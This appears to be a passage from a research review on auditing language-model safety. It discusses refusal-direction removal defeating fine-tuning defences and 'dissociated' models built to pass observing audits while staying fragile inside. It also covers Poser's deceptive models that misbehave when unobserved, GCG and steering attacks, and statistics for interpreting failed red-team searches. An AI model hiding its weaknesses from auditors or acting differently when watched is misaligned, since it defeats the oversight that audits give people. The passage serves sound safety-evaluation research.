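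Once developers train a model to resist fine-tuning, though, fine-tuning may no longer give a conservative estimate. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, studied SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they removed the refusal direction from its weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done with ordinary models. On three sets of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0–2% to 73–96%, close to the rates for the same Llama model without SEAM.

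A request counts as broken in these rates if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rates were 58%, 84% and 8%. On the third set, five variants were enough to reach 90%. TAR resisted better, but its results are harder to interpret because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test.

SEAM left the harmful knowledge in the model and protected it only against fine-tuning. A tester who used only fine-tuning could have broken the model, got a low score and mistaken that score for a cautious estimate. AdvUnlearn's resistance to familiar prompts misled testers of image models in the same way. Kuo and colleagues recommend testing such defences with simple edits as well as fine-tuning. Their own remedy, which trains the model against the edit, lowered success rates by only 10% to 20%.

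## Models that pass every test that only observes

A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have misjudged SEAM, but many audits don't alter the model. In these observing audits, the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies, or records activations while the model runs. An intervening audit changes the model's activations or weights and measures what happens. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models to show how much an observing audit can miss. They use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the safety that observing audits certify and the vulnerability that only an intervention reveals.

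### The dissociated models

The researchers took three small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, and trained a copy of each to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply whenever a program adds one fixed vector to its activations at a middle layer. The vector is only about 6% as long as the average activation at that layer. They call these copies dissociated models because their behaviour no longer matches their internal state.

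The three models prove that a model can pass audits that only observe it without being robust inside. This holds even though they were built that way on purpose. They can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Jiang and colleagues also trained an openly harmful version of each model and used it to see what had changed inside the dissociated ones. They took the activation at the last token of a harmful prompt and placed it on a scale where 0 is the original model's average and 1 is the harmful model's. At the middle layer, the dissociated models averaged 0.98 to 0.99, even on requests they went on to refuse. On those requests, their later layers moved the activation back towards the original's, to 0.10 on Gemma, 0.41 on Llama and 0.14 on Qwen.

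To check that the dissociated models' middle-layer state could produce harmful answers, the researchers copied it into the original models and used the originals' later layers to generate the reply. The originals then complied with 17% of 60 harmful requests on Gemma, 55% on Llama and 43% on Qwen, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when their own activations were copied in. The dissociated models' refusals therefore seem to depend on their later layers.

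### The two observing audits

The first audit examined only the models' replies to 60 direct harmful requests, 15 more wrapped in simple jailbreak templates, and 25 harmless prompts. The second examined activations. For each original model, Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated copy. The probe gives every reply a score between 0 and 1, and the last row of the table below is the average score for harmful answers minus the average for refusals. Each cell gives the original model's result first and the dissociated copy's second.

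| Observing audit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests answered | 0% / 0% | 1.7% / 0% | 13.3% / 5.0% |
| Jailbreak templates that worked | 6.7% / 0% | 0% / 33.3% | 20.0% / 26.7% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 96% / 96% | 96% / 96% | 100% / 96% |
| Probe's score gap | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |

On direct requests, the dissociated models looked slightly safer than the originals, but the jailbreak results are less reassuring. Llama's dissociated model complied with five of the 15 jailbreak-wrapped requests, while its original complied with none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to chance because Gemma moved the other way and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625. But that is the lowest p-value possible when the models differ on only five prompts, so the audit was too small to rule out a real difference. The same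 rates on 60 prompts would have meant 20 successful jailbreaks against none, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

A later experiment makes the Llama result look more like a real difference. Jiang and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, on 25 harmful requests to both Llama models. It succeeded on 52% of the requests with the dissociated model and 16% with the original. They class GCG as an intervention because it optimises against the model, but it produces text that anyone could type. An outside tester with good enough jailbreaks might therefore have told the two models apart. The claim that the models pass every audit that only observes covers only the audits that Jiang and colleagues ran.

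The probe missed the change because it averaged activations over the tokens of the reply, where a refusal by the dissociated model looks much like a refusal by the original. The displacement was at the last token of the prompt, which neither audit covered.

The probe also had an easy task. Each test pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and almost any competent language model would represent the difference between the two. Jiang and colleagues report the probe's scores for the original and dissociated models but not for the openly harmful ones. If the openly harmful models would also have passed, the probe could not distinguish them from the original models, and its clean result on the dissociated models was uninformative.

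An auditor who knew where to look could have seen the displacement without intervening. Jiang and colleagues measured it using the openly harmful model, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. But an auditor with the original model could directly compare its activations at the last prompt token with those of the model being audited. A large difference wouldn't prove anything, because harmless fine-tuning also moves activations, but it would be a reason to test further.

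*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general theoretical argument that a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish between two hypotheses about a model if both predict the same outputs on those tests. Recording internal states as well can distinguish between them if the recorded states differ. The dissociated models' states did differ, but not in the part of the record that the probe used.

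### Small pushes and random controls

The main intervening audit uses a gradient search to find a separate small change to the middle layer's activations for each request. The change can be no larger than the 6% vector that the dissociated models had learned to respond to, and the search isn't given that vector's direction. For comparison, the program also adds random changes of the same size.

The random control is necessary because noise alone can break refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering in a random direction raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. Without a control, a tester couldn't tell whether the model is weak in a particular direction or sensitive to disturbance in general.

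A second audit fine-tunes each model on harmful examples and records how many steps it takes before the model complies with at least 80% of 60 harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues checked every five steps, so the lowest possible result is five. The table again lists the original model first and the dissociated model second.

| Intervening audit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
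| Compliance, optimised change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Compliance, random change | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Steps to 80%, familiar data | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
| Steps to 80%, new data | 20 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5 | 18.3 / 5 |

Random changes made the models comply with at most 12% of requests, a rate reached by the original Qwen model. The dissociated models complied with at most 7%, so a tester who only added noise would have passed all three.

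Jiang and colleagues also steered the models along the trained-in direction itself, which raised Gemma's compliance from 0% to 96%. This result is more dramatic than the gradient search's but less informative, because the training aimed to produce exactly this response, while the gradient search had to find a direction without being given one.

The Qwen results show why an auditor needs something to compare a result with. The original Qwen model complied with 48% of requests under the optimised change, nearly as often as Gemma's dissociated model at 54%. An auditor given only a model that scored about 50% couldn't tell whether somebody had trained it to hide a weakness or its safety training had been weak from the start. Either would be worth knowing, but only the first would be the kind of audit gap that Jiang and colleagues built. The original Qwen model had already answered 13% of direct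 requests, so ordinary testing gave some warning of its weakness.

In the fine-tuning tests, the dissociated models may have had a head start, because the "familiar" data came from the same collection as the data used to build them, though from different rows. On an unrelated collection, they still took fewer steps on average to reach 80%, but the dissociated Gemma took 13.3 steps instead of 5. The often-quoted comparison of 5 steps with 10 to 25 applies only to the familiar data.

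### The Latent Vulnerability Score

A compliance rate shows whether a push worked but not how large it had to be. Jiang and colleagues therefore defined the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS), which measures how much safety a model's reply loses relative to the size of the change inside the model. A reward model, which is a network trained to score text, rates the harmlessness of each reply. If $y$ is the model's ordinary reply to request $x$, and $y'$ is its reply after the program adds a perturbation $\delta$ at layer $\ell$, then

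$$\mathrm{LVS}_\ell(x)=\frac{\max\left(S(y)-S(y'),\,0\right)}{\log\left(1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2\right)+\xi}$$

Here $S$ is the harmlessness score, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the length of the perturbation over all the prompt's tokens together, and $\xi$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model's score is the median over the test requests.

Suppose a reply's harmlessness falls from 2.0 to 0.5 after a perturbation of length 6.4. The logarithm of $1 + 6.4$ is about 2.0, so the LVS is $1.5/2.0=0.75$. If the same fall took a perturbation ten times as long, the denominator would rise to about 4.2 and the LVS would be 0.36. That is about half the original score, not a tenth, so the LVS isn't an ordinary rate per unit of length. Jiang and colleagues chose the logarithm to stop a few very long perturbations from dominating.

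Across 24 requests per model, the score at the middle layer rose from 0.22 to 0.56 on Gemma (a factor of 2.5), from 0.23 to 0.71 on Llama (3.1) and from 0.08 to 0.22 on Qwen (2.8). When the two versions are compared request by request, the increase is clear on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen, the typical difference was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.22, so the factor of 2.8 could be chance.

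The LVS can also mislead on its own. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no harmlessness to lose. At the layer where tokens first become vectors, Llama's dissociated model scored as high as 25.4, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the scale of the numbers there. The score also depends on how large a model's activations usually are, so scores for Gemma and Qwen can't be ranked against each other. The LVS works best for comparing versions of one model at the same layer, when read alongside their ordinary compliance rates.

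### An earlier comparison

*Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) had already compared tests that only observe a model with tests that intervene on it. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of Meta's LLaMA-13B to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always behaved well, and the other half misbehaved when the scenario implied that nobody would catch them. This gave 324 pairs of one good and one deceptive model. The tester had to pick out the deceptive model in each pair using only prompts on which both gave the same answer. Guessing would succeed half the time.

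Adding random noise to the activations identified the deceptive model in 98% of pairs, because the deceptive model began to choose bad actions while the good model mostly didn't. Comparing how fast the models learned to misbehave worked in 90% of pairs when the fine-tuning used LoRA, but only 63% when it changed all the weights. Among the tests that only observed the models, the best one measured activations related to ideas such as security and harm and scored 71%, while others did no better than guessing.

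Both studies favour intervention, but they disagree about which one to use. Noise was the best test in *Poser* and useless on the dissociated models. Full fine-tuning barely beat guessing in *Poser* and separated all three of Jiang and colleagues' pairs. The reason may be that the *Poser* models misbehave by themselves in the right circumstances, so that any disturbance can set them off, whereas a dissociated model needs a push in a suitable direction. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of weakness to expect would have to try several interventions. (The 324 pairs also share just 36 models, so the 98% rests on far fewer independent cases than it seems to.)

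### Rating safety without generating text

Other researchers have tried to learn more from observation. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates a model's safety from its activations without having it write any replies. The researchers run four kinds of prepared conversation through the model: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, the same jailbreaks with a fixed refusal in place of each reply, and plain harmful requests. At each turn, they record the activation at the last token before the model would begin its answer.

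These activations trace a path over a conversation. N-GLARE finds the region that ordinary conversations occupy and measures the angle between each step of a path and the direction leading out of that region. It then compares the distributions of these angles across kinds of conversation. A model rates well if its jailbreak paths differ clearly from its ordinary ones, relative to how much its paths for plain harmful requests differ from them, and if jailbreaks and refusals stay distinguishable to the end.

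Across more than 40 models, these ratings mostly agreed with rankings from conventional red-teaming, which used 21 test protocols and over 7,000 cases. N-GLARE needed less than 1% of the tokens and time that red-teaming did, which makes it attractive as a quick check after each round of training. But the rankings are less stable than Lin and colleagues suggest. When they switched to a different collection of jailbreaks, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, meaning about 23% of model pairs swapped places.

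The larger problem for the audit gap is that Lin and colleagues judged N-GLARE by its agreement with red-teaming. If N-GLARE rated a model unsafe that had refused everything in red-teaming, that rating would count as an error, even if a small push would have made the model comply. High agreement therefore can't show that N-GLARE finds weaknesses that red-teaming misses. It might find them, since it reads the position where the dissociated models are displaced, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try it on those models.

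An observing audit also depends on what it learns to detect. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested an internal score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones before Llama 3.1 8B replies. Of 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, 27 worked. If the score predicted success, successful attacks would usually score higher than failed ones, but they did so only 22% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the same internal features to predict the attacks' actual outcomes scored the successful attack higher 93% of the time.

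So the information was there, but the first score measured something else. However, a classifier trained on outcomes needs examples of the model failing. A dissociated model rarely fails on ordinary prompts, so the tester might already have to intervene on the model to collect those examples.

### How common the gap is

Jiang and colleagues looked for audit gaps in five publicly released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had safety training, including a Llama 3 protected by circuit breaking, and the fifth, Dolphin, had been trained not to refuse. A released model has no openly harmful counterpart, so the researchers steered each model along its own refusal direction instead. The table gives the share of 60 harmful requests that each model answered.

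| Model | No change | Optimised change | Random change | Steering, 6% | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen showed a weakness specific to one direction. Steering made it answer 16 requests, compared with 8 for the random control, and doubling the steering strength widened the difference. The effect was far smaller than the jump of 50 points or more that steering at the same strength produced in the dissociated Gemma and Llama. Four safety-trained models are too few to estimate how common the gap is, and both they and the dissociated models are small by current standards.

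The zeros for circuit breaking don't show general robustness either, because this survey didn't include fine-tuning, and fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' biology tests.

Larger pushes break models' safety training much more often. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of released models as the models wrote their replies. The attack succeeded on 96% of 100 harmful requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 89% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They scaled each vector to the length of the activation it was added to, about 17 times the length of a 6% push, though they call these perturbations small. They also counted the attack as successful on a request if it worked at any one of the model's layers. At the single weakest layer, the success rates were 41% and 45%.

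Trying 28 layers inflates the success rate. If the layers were independent, an 8% chance of success at each would break about 90% of requests. Successes tended to recur across layers, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it. Whether an ordinary model counts as fragile also depends heavily on how hard the tester pushes, and there is no agreed size of push at which breaking becomes a safety failure.

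The objection that dissociated models are artificial is weaker if somebody has a reason to make one. A supplier who needed to pass an audit that only observes could build such a model deliberately, and the existence proof shows that the audit might not catch it. Released checkpoints are better evidence about models that nobody has tried to disguise, and so far they show little of this kind of gap.

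### Open-weight and hosted models

Internal fragility is a direct threat when a model's weights are public, but the difference between a dissociated model and its original may matter less in that case than it appears to. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning used four examples per step, so the dissociated models failed after about 20 familiar examples and the originals after 40 to 100. An attacker who can fine-tune a model on 20 examples can also do so on 100, so the original models weren't safe from such an attacker either.

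The fragility might matter in some other way for a hosted model, for example if prompts can exploit it. The GCG result on Llama suggests this is possible, although Jiang and colleagues tested it on only one architecture and don't claim that prompts alone are enough.

The company running a model may also weaken its refusals unintentionally. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studied steering vectors that operators might add for harmless reasons, such as making a model follow instructions or produce JSON output. These vectors weakened refusals and substantially raised the success of jailbreaks by users with only black-box access. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces such effects partly to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction.

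Operators often quantize models, storing the weights with less precision to cut running costs. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that standard safety training can fail under quantization or small amounts of noise. Nobody has yet tested whether quantization would trigger a dissociated model's hidden weakness or erase it. An audit of the original model may therefore not apply to the version that users reach. *Steering Externalities* recommends red-teaming a steered model again before deployment.

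## How much a failed search proves

The dissociated Gemma model showed no failures on 60 direct harmful requests, even though it had an internal weakness. That result was still evidence, and fairly simple mathematics is enough to calculate how much.

### No failures in 520 prompts

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from some collection, and the model answers a share $p$ of that collection harmfully. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

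$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 520 out of 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. For Gemma's 60 requests, the limit is 4.9%. A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

The limit also applies only to the collection that the prompts came from. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, argues this with a hypothetical model that fails on one kind of prompt, which almost never appears in the test collection but makes up most of what users send. The test will nearly always find no failures, even though the model fails most of its users. More prompts from the same collection can't fix this unless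 something links the collection to what users send. When Kaur compared two standard benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from what attackers send.

Even within the collection, the 520 prompts may count as fewer independent tests, because developers often write many variations on a few templates and a model tends to treat the variations alike. If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard correction divides the count by $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, which leaves about 274. The judge can also miss harmful answers. If it misses half of them, the 0.57% limit covers only those it would catch, and the limit on the true rate rises to about 1.15%.

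### What a clean result is worth

The upper limit takes no account of how good a test is at finding problems. Kaur adds this by comparing two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let $q_1$ be the rate at which an attack succeeds on unsafe models and $q_0$ the rate at which it succeeds on acceptable ones. After $n$ independent failures, the tester should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio

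$$\Lambda=\left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n$$

The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is the chance that the attack fails on an unsafe model divided by the chance that it fails on an acceptable one. A ratio of 1 means the failed attack is no evidence of safety, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence. The evidence in bits is $-\log_2\Lambda$, so each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

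| One failed attempt | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that separates models well | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| Campaign that doesn't separate them | 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Single benchmark prompt | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0007 bits | 49.99% |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and didn't measure them. At these rates, it takes about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to match one failed campaign of the kind in the top row.

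The amount of evidence a tester needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds must fall to 1 to 100 before release makes sense. Three independent campaigns of the best kind that found nothing would bring them down to 1 to 729. Reaching 1 to 100 with benchmark prompts would take 9,204 prompts.

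Developers of self-derived attacks usually report something like $q_1$, but the formula shows that this number means little alone. An attack that breaks every model can't certify any of them, and one that rarely works on any model is just as uninformative. Examples of the latter are random noise on the dissociated models and their originals, and self-proposal by models that refuse to write attacks. A test that separates models, as fine-tuning separated O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models from their filtered ones, can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts.

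To measure $q_1$, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the forbidden ability. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it takes a model known to be acceptable. Both rates also remain uncertain when there are only a few reference models. Suppose a test succeeds on all ten unsafe reference models and on none of ten acceptable ones. The true $q_1$ could still be as low as 74% and the true $q_0$ as high as 26%, in which case a clean result provides only about 1.5 bits of evidence. The control must also resemble the model under test. For example, a $q_1$ measured by fine-tuning ordinary models would badly overstate how often the same test would succeed on a fine-tuning-resistant model like SEAM.

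### Why a campaign counts as one trial

The $n$ in the formula counts independent attempts, and an adaptive search is a single attempt however many prompts it uses. A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has made one attempt, and so has a program that runs GCG for 500 steps. The 90% in the table is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, so it already includes the benefit of all those prompts. Counting them as 100 attempts would turn 3.17 bits into 317. A second attempt has to start over with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

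Even separate runs can fail for the same reason. Suppose the 90% arises because a search always breaks nine out of ten unsafe models and never breaks the tenth. If the first run fails on an unsafe model, four more runs will fail on it too. The formula would give 15.85 bits for the five failures, but if repeated runs also always give the same result on any acceptable model, the real figure stays at 3.17. This could easily happen in practice. When Safe Latent Diffusion's steering hid useful gradients from P4D, running P4D again with a new random seed would have hit the same problem. Failures by five different methods are therefore probably stronger evidence than five failures by one.

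Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and candidate failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, no failures gives 3.78 bits of evidence and one failure gives 2.77. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is odd because both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times, so even one failure is fewer than expected. If a single harmful answer of some kind would be unacceptable, one failure is enough to fail the model, however many other prompts it handled safely.

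### When success rates can be compared

Discrimination compares two success rates, so it makes sense only if the tester measured both in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues say that rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the measurements are accurate enough to reflect it.

Published comparisons often break the first condition. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies a model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, both on Llama 2 13B. But the GCG figure was based on one response per request, while the other was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 responses, eight from each of 49 settings. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and gave them to Llama 2 7B with no attack, sampling 50 responses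 to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

Some of those requests were barely harmful. The original study had labelled ten requests on political activities as violations of providers' policies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's. A high success rate on the other nine is weak evidence about safety.

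The second condition can fail even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. If $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{(share of harmful answers caught)}\times\alpha+\text{(share of harmless answers flagged)}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both answer harmfully half the time, and a judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally unsafe.

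The remedy is to check the judge separately for each model and each attack. This especially matters for attacks on internals, because steering and pruning can make a model write strange or broken text. One judge that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss flagged responses as harmful when they contained only special tokens.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A limit of one in 174 is far too loose for a model that answers billions of requests. Lowering it to one in a billion by plain sampling would take about three billion prompts with no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines whether using a model's internals could give a useful estimate from far fewer prompts.

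They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random sequences of Python tokens. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest probability of coming next. To find the true probabilities of these events, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

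Their best methods used importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution $p$, the program draws them from another distribution $r$ that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

If the new distribution makes the event happen in one run out of ten, and the inputs that cause it have an average weight $p/r$ of 1 in 100,000, the estimate is one in a million. One method builds $r$ from gradients, raising the probability of tokens that push the model towards the target. Another turns GCG's token swaps into a random walk through possible inputs.

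Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which records the last activation before the output for many ordinary inputs instead of looking for inputs that cause the event. It splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ real activations give $n^2$ artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This gives the right answer only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

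Both kinds of method beat plain sampling. Importance sampling did best overall, and the GCG-based walk had the advantage on the larger models. But if importance sampling finds no input that causes the event, its estimate is zero, which gives no new information to a tester whose attack has already failed. Extrapolation can still give an estimate in that case. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

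The scoring rule gave a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate that was ten times too low and 1.4 to one that was ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have had an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero. Extrapolation tended to overestimate, and did so most for these same tokens. The paper's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, then changes them at random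 while keeping them near the normal range.

This method did better than the older extrapolation when high and low errors counted about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it usually erred on the high side. That makes the older method the better conservative estimate, though it isn't guaranteed to err high on other models. The new method sometimes seriously underestimated probabilities because the distribution it used for normal activations didn't match the real one in the tails. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$.

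These experiments predict single tokens from tiny models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates something closer to real harm, the chance that an ordinary chat model gives a harmful answer to a question. The question is fixed, and the randomness comes from sampling the response. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. With 10,000 sampled responses per question, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

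To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues steered the model with its own refusal direction so that harmful answers became common. They sampled from the steered model and applied the same correction, using each response's probability under the original and steered models. The results generally agreed with the full count and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Steering alone shows only what a modified model can do, but with the correction it gives an estimate of how often the unmodified model answers harmfully. That estimate supports a stronger claim than a successful or failed attack can, but a tester needs the weights to get it this way.

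The estimated chance of a harmful answer applies only to the exact wording of the question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to make the new versions more likely to get a harmful answer. For one question to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The low figure is hard to verify, since 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain no harmful answer, but rewording clearly made a large difference.

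### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than a developer has tested. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

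Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

$$\ln\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In effect, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has halved. The forecast keeps halving it, giving $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failure at all.

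For their main test, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results on much larger sets, up to 90,000 prompts for the worst case. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

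| Forecast | Average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method also underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, so it isn't reliable as a conservative estimate.

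Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes a single run of the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and looked for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although many of the probabilities were already fairly high. Angell and colleagues' method could reduce the computation such tests need. They used it to predict the worst case among reworded questions, but only for a set about 2.3 times as large as the one they had measured.

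The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who runs GCG isn't drawing prompts at random, and Jones and colleagues didn't test adaptive attackers or any change in the kind of prompt. Forecasts and gradient searches therefore can't replace each other, because a forecast estimates what will turn up by chance and a gradient search is used to look for what somebody could find on purpose.

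Later work extends this approach without removing that limit. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studies attackers who try many random variations of one prompt. A statistical model with five parameters, fitted to 100 variations, predicted success rates for up to 10,000 on five open models. Earlier papers had fitted a power law with a fixed exponent, but Biroli found that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate. In the statistical model, the share of prompts for which every attempt has failed eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power law would predict, so a curve fitted to a short test could make an AI model look safer against a persistent attacker than it is. Biroli states that the statistical model doesn't cover step-by-step searches like GCG.

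*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the target's internals. It turns random numbers into prompts using another model's embeddings, then splits the rare event into steps, as Parulekar and Liu did with activations. With as few as 200 prompts, it estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. The models tested for length included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

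### Certificates for text

Unlike these estimates, a mathematical certificate doesn't depend on where the prompts come from. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example for language models, a method called erase-and-check. It is designed to stop attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, and it relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe.

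In the simplest version, the program checks the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each removal, until it has removed $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose the filter flags a request $P$, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so the program must reject the prompt. The proof holds for every suffix of that length, even if the attacker knows everything about the filter. For example, 21 checks cover all $10^{100}$ suffixes of twenty tokens from a 100,000-token vocabulary.

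The certified rate is therefore the share of harmful requests that the filter recognises with nothing added. With Llama 2 as the filter, that was 92%. A smaller classifier trained for the purpose recognised 100%, but its training data came from the same collection as the test. A filter that flagged every prompt would also have a certified rate of 100%, so the results on safe prompts matter just as much. With up to twenty tokens erased, the system accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the classifier.

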